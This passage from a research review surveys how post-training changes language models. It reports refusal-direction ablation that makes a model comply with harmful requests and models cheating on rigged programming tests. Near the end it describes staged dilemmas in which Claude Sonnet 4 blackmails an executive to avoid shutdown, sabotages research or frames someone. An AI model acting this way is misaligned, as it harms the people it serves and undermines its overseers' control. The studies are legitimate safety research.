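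These comparisons have the drawback of being observational. Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version differ by everything Meta did between the two. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) points out that released models confound the training data, the objective, the size of the update and the training history, so a difference between two checkpoints could come from any of them. The prompts often differ too, because a base model usually needs worked examples to answer in a usable form, while a post-trained model is meant to be prompted in a chat layout. Giving both models the same prompt removes that difference. A few developers, including those of the OLMo and Apertus models, also release a checkpoint after each stage, so researchers can see at which stage a change happened.

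### Where a model processes facts

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with post-trained versions of each. To find where the models store facts, the researchers used causal tracing. It starts with a pair of statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", which the model has to label TRUE or FALSE. The researchers record the model's activations at every layer and token for both statements. They then run the false statement again, but replace a single activation with the one from the true statement. If the ratio of P(TRUE) to P(FALSE) rises sharply, that location carries information the model uses to judge the statement. Repeating this for every location produces a map of where that information is.

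The maps for Llama's base and post-trained versions were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements, including one set of facts that appear in the post-training data. The correlations probably overstate the similarity, because the researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps, so unimportant locations match automatically. Some individual locations differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each map also averages over many statements, so it shows where a model processes facts of a certain kind but not whether the model still has a particular fact.

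Moving activations between models is a more direct test. When Du and colleagues inserted the base model's activations into the post-trained model, the answer nearly always changed as expected. The reverse replacement often failed. The post-trained model could therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, but it had also developed new ones that the base model could not use.

### Directions for truth, refusal and confidence

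The same group subtracted averages, as in steering, to find a direction in each model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. They computed it from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. When used to classify the Instruct model's activations, the base model's direction was between 2.3 points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the Instruct model's own. Adding either direction to the Instruct model's activations flipped its answers between TRUE and FALSE about equally well.

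Refusal was different. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then removed each direction from the Instruct model's activations on harmful requests, and added it on harmless ones:

| Direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model's own | 1% | 100% |
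| Tülu 3 SFT model's | 36% | 98% |
| Base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect. The direction from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, which a different organisation had trained from the same base, worked fairly well, so the two training recipes had produced similar mechanisms for refusing.

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, but the base model's direction may also be a poor estimate. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests to begin with, and removing its direction lowered this to 17%. When the researchers added the same direction to the Tülu 3 SFT model, the SFT model refused 85% of harmless requests, so the base model already had something that post-training could use.

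Researchers comparing base and post-trained models could not explain why the models' confidence differed. They examined entropy neurons, which make a model's output probabilities more or less spread out without changing which token ranks highest. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights. This rules out a change in those weights as the main cause, but the neurons could still matter if post-training changed how strongly they respond.

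### When a model represents something but misjudges it

A direction that survives post-training is useful only if the model's answers still depend on it. Laubrock also tested this with the task of telling AI-written German texts from human ones, using six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Authorship is a property of the text in the prompt, so a model doesn't need to recall facts to judge it.

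Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, separated human-written from AI-written text well. Their median sensitivity (d') was 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The sensitivity of the models' own answers was mostly close to zero and often negative. A negative value means that a model rated human texts as more likely to be AI-written than texts an AI had written. With identical prompts, post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), with a drop in 14 of 18 combinations of model and text type.

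Laubrock calculated d' from the AUC, so a shift in criterion can't explain the fall. But the size of the fall depended on the prompt's wording, and only 8 of the 18 combinations showed a fall with all three wordings Laubrock tried.

In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the change on textbook summaries came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OLMo 2's sensitivity went from −0.12 to −0.50 during SFT and stayed about the same through DPO and reinforcement learning. Apertus's fell from 0.43 to −0.04. Later stages can also matter. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found a large change in activations between the SFT and DPO checkpoints on arithmetic problems that involve carrying digits, and a much smaller one from DPO to the final model.

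To find which weights were responsible, Laubrock built hybrids with lower layers from one checkpoint and upper layers from the other. Replacing the first 8 of the 32 layers in Apertus's SFT checkpoint with the base model's restored its sensitivity to 0.59. The reverse combination, with only the first 8 layers from the SFT checkpoint, scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to reproduce the whole decline. The location is approximate because some hybrids, including the Apertus ones, did better or worse than both of the models they came from.

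Zhao and colleagues found that the internal representations of base and fine-tuned models differ most in the final layers, but a large difference there can depend on changes in earlier layers. In the five pairs of released models that *Same Targets, Different Computation* examined, the effect of swapping the late layers depended on which model the earlier layers came from.

Laubrock also swapped activations between checkpoints. From the middle of the network onward, swapping the activations for the text made no difference, while swapping those for the question and answer cue after it transferred most or all of the decline. Fine-tuning had mainly changed how the models used their representations of the text. In the lower layers of Apertus, however, the text's own representation contributed to the decline. In some of the other models, including both Gemma models, probes at the position where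 the answer forms also became less accurate, so some of the information no longer reached that position.

Post-training can also repair this kind of failure. In every base model, probes could perfectly separate true from false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". But the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus labelled almost all of these statements false, with sensitivities of 0.80 and −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning raised sensitivity to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54, the test's maximum, for Apertus. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged these statements perfectly.

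The training data may explain why the model got worse at judging authorship but better at judging truth. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock's search found none to judge whether an AI had written a text. In an experiment on the OLMo 2 base model, Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements on news articles to 20,000 ordinary conversations. Sensitivity on the newspaper segments rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random. On chat messages it fell to −0.58, because the features that indicate AI authorship in news indicate human authorship in chats. The probes' accuracy on the text itself hardly changed. Training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the released model's decline, so the cause of that decline remains unknown.

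### What narrow fine-tuning leaves in the activations

The effects of fine-tuning inside a model are much easier to see when the training covers only one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines 33 models that researchers had trained for experiments. Twenty had learned false facts through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated texts that resemble pretraining documents. The others had learned to give bad advice, to hide a word in a guessing game, or to express a love of cats.

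The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these differences into words and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write. When they added the difference to a model trained on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote something like a baking manual.

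To measure how informative the differences were, the researchers asked GPT-5 to work out what each model's training had been about. It identified the general subject in 91% of cases when given the differences and five queries to the models, compared with 39% when given 50 queries but not the differences.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. When they replaced the activations along this direction with the original model's, the fine-tuned model got worse at predicting its training data. Two of the three models tested also got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. The mixture also made one small Llama model learn the false facts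 less well.

Some of the change made by a small fine-tuning experiment is a constant shift, present even on unrelated text. Broad chat training left few or no traces of this kind, so a small experiment can give a misleading picture of full-scale post-training.

### Counting the questions a model loses and gains

Behavioural comparisons usually report a model's average accuracy before and after training, which can hide large changes. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options:

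| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 55 | 15 |
| **Wrong before** | 15 | 15 |

Accuracy is 70% both before and after post-training, but the model now gets 15 questions wrong that it used to get right. Its 15 newly correct answers do not make up for this if a user needs one of the answers it lost.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted both kinds of change in nearly 30 pairs of models. Some of the changes come from luck, so they subtract an estimate of how many right answers would turn wrong through guessing alone:

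(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Here k is the number of options. A model that guesses among four options is wrong three times for every time it is right, so 30 wrong answers imply about 10 lucky guesses. Multiplying those 10 by the 30% error rate after training gives 3, so the corrected loss in the example is 12 questions instead of 15. The corrected gain is also 12.

This correction is probably too small. The formula treats a question that the model guessed before training as no harder than average afterwards. If the 40 answers the model doesn't know are the same before and after training, each lucky guess has a 75% chance of turning wrong, so luck would cause 7.5 losses on average, not 3. Even after the correction, a model whose knowledge had not changed would appear to have forgotten 4.5% of the questions and learned another 4.5%.

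Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low when it affects less than 10% of questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, which was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge. It also produced substantial gains in mathematics. Training base models to reason before answering, whether with SFT or RL, caused similar forgetting and larger gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models generally forgot less. Further reasoning training of a model that already followed instructions, using a small dataset, caused little forgetting and few gains outside mathematics.

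Many of these losses may come from how the models were tested rather than from lost knowledge. One group of models trained to reason about code appeared to forget a lot, but when the answer options were numbers, they often replied with the number instead of the required letter. The prompts also differed: base models were given a few worked examples, while instruction-tuned models were given none and had to write out their reasoning before answering. Harmon and colleagues accept that when a model no longer answers a question correctly, the test may have failed to elicit knowledge it still has. They attribute much of the gain to better instruction following.

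### Drift in default behaviour

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test suite that measures behaviour separately from knowledge. Its three parts test what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, before and after further training on legal or medical data. The models had already been post-trained, so the results concern later adaptation rather than turning a base model into an assistant.

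Supervised fine-tuning changed default behaviour most. The table shows percentage changes relative to each family's starting level after SFT on the legal data:

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Coverage of relevant information | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

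Knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, mostly in mathematics and programming. The Llama models lost up to 29.4% on multilingual tests. Such changes may not show up on a standard benchmark. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

DPO caused much less drift than SFT. It left knowledge largely intact, reduced verbosity by at most 6.7%, and lowered multilingual test scores by about 9%. Running DPO after SFT reversed some of the damage. For example, Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. But DPO also made Llama models 7.1% less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

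The two methods used different data, which confounds the comparison. The pattern held when Thede and colleagues replaced the legal data with general-purpose data from Tülu 3, so the subject matter is unlikely to be the cause. However, they did not tune the training settings for each model, and these settings can strongly affect forgetting under SFT. LoRA with smaller added matrices reduced the drift, but the models also learned less about law.

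CapTrack calls all of these changes forgetting, which is too broad a use of the word. A lawyer may prefer shorter answers without bullet points, and a model that writes them has not necessarily lost the ability to write longer ones. Testing whether it has requires asking it for a longer answer.

### Losing the ability to take another view

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each expressing one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a Gemma model to prefer one side, then tested them on new questions. This controlled experiment avoids the confounding in released models, but its training was much more one-sided than a developer's would be.

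With SFT, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all the new questions early in the first pass through the data. They also gradually stopped following prompts that told them to choose the other side. DPO and reinforcement learning had the same effect, and it was stronger when the KL penalty was weaker.

Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models could no longer tell which option matched the requested view, or could tell but did not choose it. They described one side and asked the models which option expressed it. The models got worse at this as they got worse at following the instruction. In most cases where a model failed to follow the instruction, it also failed to identify the matching option, and the researchers classify these as cases where the model can't comply rather than won't.

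The final Llama models may still be able to recognise both sides' views, even though they scored close to zero on this test. A question counted as recognised only if the model matched both sides to the right options, which random guessing would achieve about 25% of the time. A model that always picks the favoured option would also score close to zero, even if it still understood both views. Some models that no longer chose the other side's option could still write arguments for that side, although further training weakened this ability too.

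Brief training on the recognition questions, without any prompts that asked a model to adopt a view, raised both scores from near zero to over 90% on new questions. The models mostly kept their trained preference. This fast recovery suggests that the one-sided training had made the other view hard to access but had not erased it. Part of the recovery may come from practice with the wording, which was similar in both kinds of prompt.

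### Do the facts survive?

Laubrock's tests included true and false statements about a wide range of facts. The table gives the sensitivity of the probes and of the models' own answers for the four families whose base models reliably answered "True" or "False":

| Model | Probe, before | Probe, after | Answers, before | Answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.15 | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.84 |
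| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.95 | 2.09 | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.28 | 2.15 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.89 | 1.64 | 1.61 | 1.34 |

In the first three models, neither measure changed much. This agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that post-trained models still use the base model's representations of facts, and with the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim about knowledge. In OLMo 3, however, the probe and the answers both got worse by about the same amount, as one would expect if some of the information had become weaker or no longer reached the position where the answer forms.

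Harmon and colleagues found losses in general knowledge, which seem to contradict this result, but both findings can be right. Sensitivity is an average, so it could stay the same if a model lost some facts and recalled others better. Comparing answers to individual questions reveals these gains and losses, but it can't show whether a missing fact is gone from the weights or only harder to elicit.

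A model's access to knowledge is less stable than the knowledge itself. In both the judgements of authorship and the loss of steerability, probes or a little retraining could still recover the information. Researchers could test whether the same is true of the general-knowledge questions the model no longer answers correctly by sampling many answers to each and training probes on the activations. If the correct answer never appeared and no probe could find it, that would be much better evidence of forgetting than a wrong letter on a multiple-choice test.

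## Small head-to-head tests of candidate methods

Comparing released checkpoints rarely shows which method caused a change. A developer choosing between methods can instead run a proof-of-concept test, applying each method separately to the same small model and measuring the same behaviour each time. These tests take little compute, but they often don't rule out other causes of the result.

### What a fair test needs

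A test should start from a definition of the behaviour that another researcher could apply, such as "the share of wrong sums that the model approves", not an impression such as "more honest". The rest of the design serves to exclude other explanations:

| What to include | What could otherwise explain the result |
|---|---|
| A definition of the behaviour, fixed in advance | The researcher picked the measure on which the method did best |
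| A prompt that simply asks for the behaviour | The model would already do it on request |
| Equal data and tuning effort for every method | One method had better examples or more attempts |
| A random steering direction, or shuffled training labels | Any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect |
| Test formats that the training did not use | The model learned an answer word or a layout |
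| Tests of facts and skills before and after | The method damaged the model or taught it new content |
| Several training runs with different random seeds | One run was lucky |

A method can look much better than a rival just because the researcher tried more settings for it. Suppose a method has 20 equally good settings, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 3.7 points too high on average, while the score of a rival tried only once will have no such bias. Choosing the setting on one group of questions and reporting the score on another removes the bias.

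*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) applies this idea to steering. The researchers looked for the layer and strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses on other benchmarks within a set limit, and fixed that choice before the final test. The usable range depended on the behaviour, the layer and the model, so settings from one study may not suit another.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used most of these controls to test a way of making reasoning models double-check themselves less. The method adds a fixed direction to the activations of Qwen3-1.7B at paragraph breaks. Vitenko chose the strength on separate development questions and decided in advance to accept a loss of accuracy only if its 95% confidence interval stayed above −2 points. On the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions, with four samples each, the results were:

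| | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 45.8% | −0.82 |
| Prompt asking for a concise solution | 34.9% | −0.09 |

Vitenko tried three random directions of the same length on 997 of these questions. None saved any tokens, so merely disturbing the model does not explain the saving. Steering looks much less useful when compared with prompting, though. A two-sentence instruction achieved three quarters of the saving with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other 322 questions, which were harder on average, the prompted model was 2.8 points more accurate than the steered one.

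Vitenko counted doubts by looking for English words such as "Wait", a definition that can miss doubts expressed in other ways. When another method banned those words, the model in one example continued checking its work, but in Chinese.

### Emotion and personality

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, compared prompting, SFT, DPO and steering as ways to give a model an emotion or a personality trait. For emotions, they asked the model to pick its current feeling from a list. They also had it describe its feelings, invent a personal memory and complete ambiguous stories, and GPT-4o labelled the emotion in what it wrote. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged over three seeds:

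| Method | Right emotion in free text | Right emotion picked from list | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, instruction only | 74.6% | 100% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Steering every layer, high strength | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Steering two middle layers | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
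| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Strong steering of every layer produced the right emotion most often, but the text was close to incoherent. Banayeeanzade and colleagues considered a method to have failed if its average fluency was below 4. By that standard, the prompt with examples performed clearly best. Results were broadly similar for three other models. Human annotators ranked the methods in much the same order as GPT-4o, although their absolute scores differed.

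The comparison between SFT and DPO is less fair. The SFT run in the table used everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, while the DPO run used text from internet users and far fewer training steps. Both were among the best configurations the researchers found, and more DPO training gave erratic results. The difference in data could still explain part of the gap.

The ranking also depended on the form of the test. Models trained for extraversion with SFT or DPO did well on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire but showed less of the trait when they described in their own words how they would handle a situation. On that open-ended test, steering a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt.

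As a side effect, adding joy or anger made the model correct false statements in users' questions less often, though it may still have had the information needed to correct them. Joy also made it more likely to answer restricted requests, even when the researchers induced the joy with a prompt.

### Copying another model's habits

Emotions are at least easy to name in a prompt. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, studied less obvious habits of AI agents on everyday tasks, such as when an agent asks the user a question, whether it states its assumptions and how often it searches the web. They defined 23 such habits, each with a few possible labels, and described a model by how often it received each label. The similarity between two models is

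1 − average over the 23 habits of ½ Σ |p − q|

where p and q are the two models' rates for each label. If one agent asks a question on 70% of tasks and another on 20%, for example, they differ by 0.5 on that habit.

Song and colleagues then trained Gemma 4 12B to behave more like Claude Opus 5, the model least similar to it. For SFT, Gemma imitated 258 records of Opus at work on 86 tasks. For DPO, it learned to prefer Opus's records to its own in 774 pairs. They tested both versions on 17 new tasks:

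| | Similarity to Opus | Similarity to original Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.604 | – |
| After SFT | 0.601 | 0.908 |
| After DPO | 0.607 | 0.932 |

Neither method moved Gemma measurably closer to Opus. The upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals were gains of 0.029 for SFT and 0.037 for DPO, so neither run is likely to have closed more than a tenth of the gap. Both trained models came somewhat closer to Opus in rechecking their work after feedback and moved further away in handling missing information. No change in any individual habit remained significant after correcting for the 23 habits tested.

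This is weak evidence that SFT and DPO cannot transfer habits, because the training was light. SFT made 27 weight updates and DPO made 75, both with LoRA and a single seed. A decision such as whether to ask a question also takes up only a few tokens of a long record, so most of the training signal probably concerned other things. Testing the models again on the 86 training tasks would help show whether they failed to learn Opus's habits or learned them but did not apply them to new tasks.

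Prompting had a larger effect in the same study, but on an easier problem. The researchers told Gemma to adopt its rarest behaviour on each habit in turn, which raised the average rate of those behaviours from 3.3% to 21.5%. Heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 3.2% to 96.5%, while the target behaviour for missing information stayed at 1.6%. Each prompt described one behaviour explicitly, whereas the fine-tuned models had to learn 23 habits at once from examples, so the results do not show that prompting works better than training. Mostly the same habits were easy or hard to change in the larger Gemma 4 31B, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two models' shifts.

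### Getting censored models to state what they know

Emotions and work habits involve little factual knowledge. The censored Qwen models offer a more direct test, because they occasionally state the political facts they usually withhold. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* compares several ways to make them state those facts reliably. The researchers tuned each method on 10 questions and tested it on another 90. An uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, supplied more than 1,500 facts that good answers might contain, and a third model judged whether each response stated, omitted or contradicted them.

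For honesty fine-tuning, the researchers trained the models on two kinds of conversation. In one, the assistant answers honestly even though its instructions encourage deception. In the other, it admits that its previous reply was deceptive. None of the conversations was about the censored subjects. Across ten responses to each question, the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, stated 26% of the facts before this training and 73% after.

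That was far more than it stated with any other method, including an instruction to be truthful, 16 truthful answers in the prompt, and steering towards truthfulness. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning also helped, but it did not outperform the other methods by as much.

Few other experiments separate behaviour from knowledge as well as this one. The training data contained none of the facts, so the new answers must have come from knowledge the model already had. It is also unlikely that an uncensored teacher passed on the facts in some hidden way, because examples written by the censored models themselves generally worked better than examples from Western models.

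Part of the improvement in truthfulness may have come from weakening the censorship training rather than from teaching the model honesty. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, also made the answers more truthful, and so did filling the prompt with unrelated conversations. However, the honesty data worked better than Alpaca.

Counting stated facts also favours long answers. For instance, sampling Qwen3-32B without the chat template raised the count partly because the answers were much longer. Asking the fine-tuned model about uncensored subjects would help show whether it had stopped withholding facts or had started giving fuller answers to everything. All the methods still produced some false answers.

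### Labels that describe how a response is judged

Some new methods keep the usual training but add text to the prompts. One of these, evaluation-conditioned training, adds a label to each training prompt describing the standard for judging the response. At test time, the developer supplies a better standard than any the model saw in training. *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training* reports two small experiments with this method.

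The first test concerned political bias. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.2 3B on about 1,900 news articles that leaned left or right to varying degrees. One copy was trained without labels, one with labels that correctly described each article's slant, and one with randomly shuffled labels. The researchers then asked all three for unbiased articles on 200 new topics, and gave the two labelled copies an "unbiased" label that had not appeared in training.

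Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated articles from the copy with correct labels as 53.9% less biased than articles from the copy without labels, and 41.8% less biased than articles from the copy with shuffled labels. If the unlabelled copy's bias is set at 100, the shuffled copy's is about 79 and the correctly labelled copy's is about 46. Having labels at all may therefore account for about 21 points of the reduction, and matching them to the articles for the other 33.

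However, fine-tuning had caused most of the bias that the labels reduced. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model passed the objectivity test on 97.5% of its articles when given the "unbiased" label. In reply to a reader's criticism, the researchers agreed that the method had only recovered an ability that fine-tuning on biased articles had destroyed. Fine-tuning may have hidden the ability rather than destroyed it, since a label the model had never seen in training could restore it.

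The second experiment tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to approve a user's wrong answer. Qwen 2.5 7B had to judge immediately whether a user's single-digit sum was right. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong sum and a reward of s for approving one, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5. If s is spread evenly over that range, the average reward for approving a wrong sum is 1, the same as for rejecting it. Without labels, the reward therefore doesn't favour honesty about wrong sums. When the label includes s, the model can learn that approving a wrong sum gets the higher reward only if s is above 1.

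When the researchers set the label to zero, lower than any value in training, the labelled model approved fewer wrong sums and judged more sums correctly than the models trained without labels or with shuffled ones. The original model judged only 52.7% correctly with this label, but a model of its size can almost certainly add single digits, so the training probably elicited an ability the model already had.

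The bias experiment worked with little tuning. The sycophancy experiment needed a bold label, an extra reward for varied output, and careful choices of learning rate and LoRA size. The researchers looked for changes that strengthened the labelled method, which may have disadvantaged the baselines.

### Prompts that push against the examples

In *Research note on window shifting training*, Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh varied the prompt during SFT in a different way. If a model learns to write short answers even when asked for long ones, it might write especially short ones when asked for brevity. They tested this on GPT-4.1 with 500 examples per run. Length suits this test because it is easy to measure and changing it requires no new facts.

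On average, the effect followed a simple rule:

new length ÷ old length ≈ √(length of the examples ÷ length the training prompt normally produces)

If the examples are a quarter as long as the model's usual replies to the training prompt, training makes its replies about half as long. Prompts that conflicted with the examples therefore strengthened the average effect of training.

But with a request for brevity at test time, the best of these models wrote answers 19.0% shorter than the original model's, slightly less than the 20.1% reduction after plain SFT. This is probably because the training also taught the model to respond less to requests about length. Before training, the standard deviation of the model's average answer lengths across different requests was 0.81 times their mean. Plain SFT raised this ratio to 0.89, while training on short answers to requests for very long ones cut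 it to 0.29.

The results were different on other models. The best result was 10% shorter than with plain SFT on GPT-4.1 nano, but 27% longer on Llama 3.3 70B and 30% longer on Qwen3 235B. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh suspect that poor training settings explain much of the difference for Llama and Qwen.

They also tried the method on a more important behaviour, cheating on programming tests. Each problem came with three test cases, one deliberately wrong, so a model could pass all three only by writing code to fit the error. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 100 honest solutions greatly reduced cheating, and the training prompt made almost no difference.

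### How a 15-point gain became an 8-point loss

Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, tried to train very small models to check their work, admit uncertainty and respond to feedback. Several larger models wrote the 1,085 training examples in stages, with one model drafting a response and others making it more rigorous and criticising it. Fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on these examples seemed to double its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Sadasivan then repeated the test with a higher limit on the length of each answer:

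| Output limit | Original model | Trained model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 14.6% | 29.9% | +15.3 |
| 1,024 tokens | 36.0% | 28.0% | −8.0 |

Doubling the limit raised the original model's score by 21.4 points and lowered the trained model's by 1.9. The short limit had apparently cut off many of the original model's answers before the code was finished. Sadasivan also blames long reasoning by the trained model, but the scores suggest that the limit mainly lowered the original model's score. The 8-point loss amounts to 13 problems, which could be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that the gain was not real.

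The trained model also seemed to gain 33.9 points when Claude Opus 4.6 scored responses to 500 test cases for how well they handled uncertainty. The gain came from the judge giving credit for cautious phrases whether or not caution was appropriate. When Sadasivan scored both models under identical conditions, the trained model got 12.07 out of 25 and the original 12.39. The trained model had learned to write phrases such as "let me reconsider", but it corrected its first answer 7.5% of the time when told it was wrong, compared with 10.5% for the original.

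Sadasivan found these errors before publishing and tried again with other models. On a coding test, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 83.5% to 67.7%. About 89% of its training responses were essays instead of code, and it had started answering programming questions with essays.

After SFT and then DPO on French cooking, Gemma 4 E2B included 37.9% of the required facts in its answers, down from 45.2%, even though its training examples contained the right answers. Sadasivan thinks the model learned the examples' uniform style instead of their varied content. The facts it left out may still have been stored in the model.

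Methods that left the weights unchanged did no better. In five trials, Sadasivan weakened selected attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. Only one trial appeared to work, and its result disappeared with a different random seed.

A classifier that used the model's activations to predict whether its answer was right had an AUC of 0.68 in cross-validation on 100 prompts, but only 0.52 on 193 new prompts, barely better than chance. None of the methods changed the model's disposition without either damaging the content of its answers or merely making it imitate a style.

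The five models in the study had at most about 2.3 billion effective parameters, so larger ones might do better. The coding data contained essays, which suggests that some failures came from the examples rather than from SFT or DPO themselves.

### Which rankings hold up

Prompting has the most consistent record in these tests. It was the best method for emotions, nearly matched steering on easy mathematics problems, and was among the strongest methods on the censored models. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) also reports that steering methods still have difficulty outperforming prompting. The clearest exception is the smaller censored model, where honesty fine-tuning revealed far more facts than any prompt did. When a prompt works, the model already has the ability, and training only needs to make its use the default.

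Steering offers finer control over the strength of a change, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues, Vitenko, and the researchers who studied censored models all found that too much of it makes the output worse. Vitenko's method also lowered accuracy on competition mathematics by 3 to 7 points at every model size from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters.

The ranking of SFT and DPO is much less consistent across experiments. SFT changed behaviour more in the emotion experiments, and also when Vitenko fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own steered solutions to mathematics problems. SFT reduced token use by 33.2% and accuracy by 0.85 points, while DPO reduced token use by 9.7% and accuracy by 0.40 points. SFT on the model's shortest unsteered solutions reduced token use by only 0.2%, so the larger reduction came from the steered text and not from fine-tuning in general.

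But DPO changed behaviour far more than SFT when Geng and colleagues trained a model on the number of headings. RL beat both when Yang and colleagues compared four methods on factual recall. DPO may work best when the two responses in each pair differ mainly in the target behaviour. The pairs in the headings experiment came close to this, whereas the records from Opus and Gemma differed in almost everything. This explanation is a guess, because none of these tests varied how closely the responses matched.

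Surface features of the text, such as symbols, length and cautious phrases, were easier to change than the way a model works. A test that measures only these features can therefore make a method look more effective than it is, especially when another language model is the judge. The human check supports the ranking of methods for emotions, but Sadasivan's largest gain disappeared under fairer judging.

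Model size had no consistent effect, partly because researchers often changed the training settings along with the model. Only the censorship and French cooking experiments scored individual facts, so in the others the model could have gained or lost facts without anyone noticing.

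## Tests by AI developers on their own models

Small experiments don't show whether a method still works on a model that has gone through a developer's full training. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published tests on their own large models. These tests are much closer to real conditions, but outsiders can check less of the work because the developers chose the training data, wrote many of the tests and often used language models to grade the answers.

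### Training data for staged dilemmas

Anthropic tests for what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. In one staged dilemma, the model handles a company's email. The emails show that an executive is about to shut the model down and that he is having an affair, so the model could blackmail him. A second dilemma lets the model sabotage research, and a third lets it frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time, averaged over the three dilemmas.

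A lack of knowledge does not explain these failures. The prompt contains the relevant facts, and models that chose blackmail often acknowledged beforehand that their action could be considered blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failures to a gap in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. The paper argues that in an unfamiliar setting, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

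They fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several datasets and repeated the test:

| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasons in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

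Claude generated dilemmas much like those in the test, and a language model filtered out every response in which the assistant took the harmful action. Training on the remaining examples, about 10,000 of them, helped only a little.

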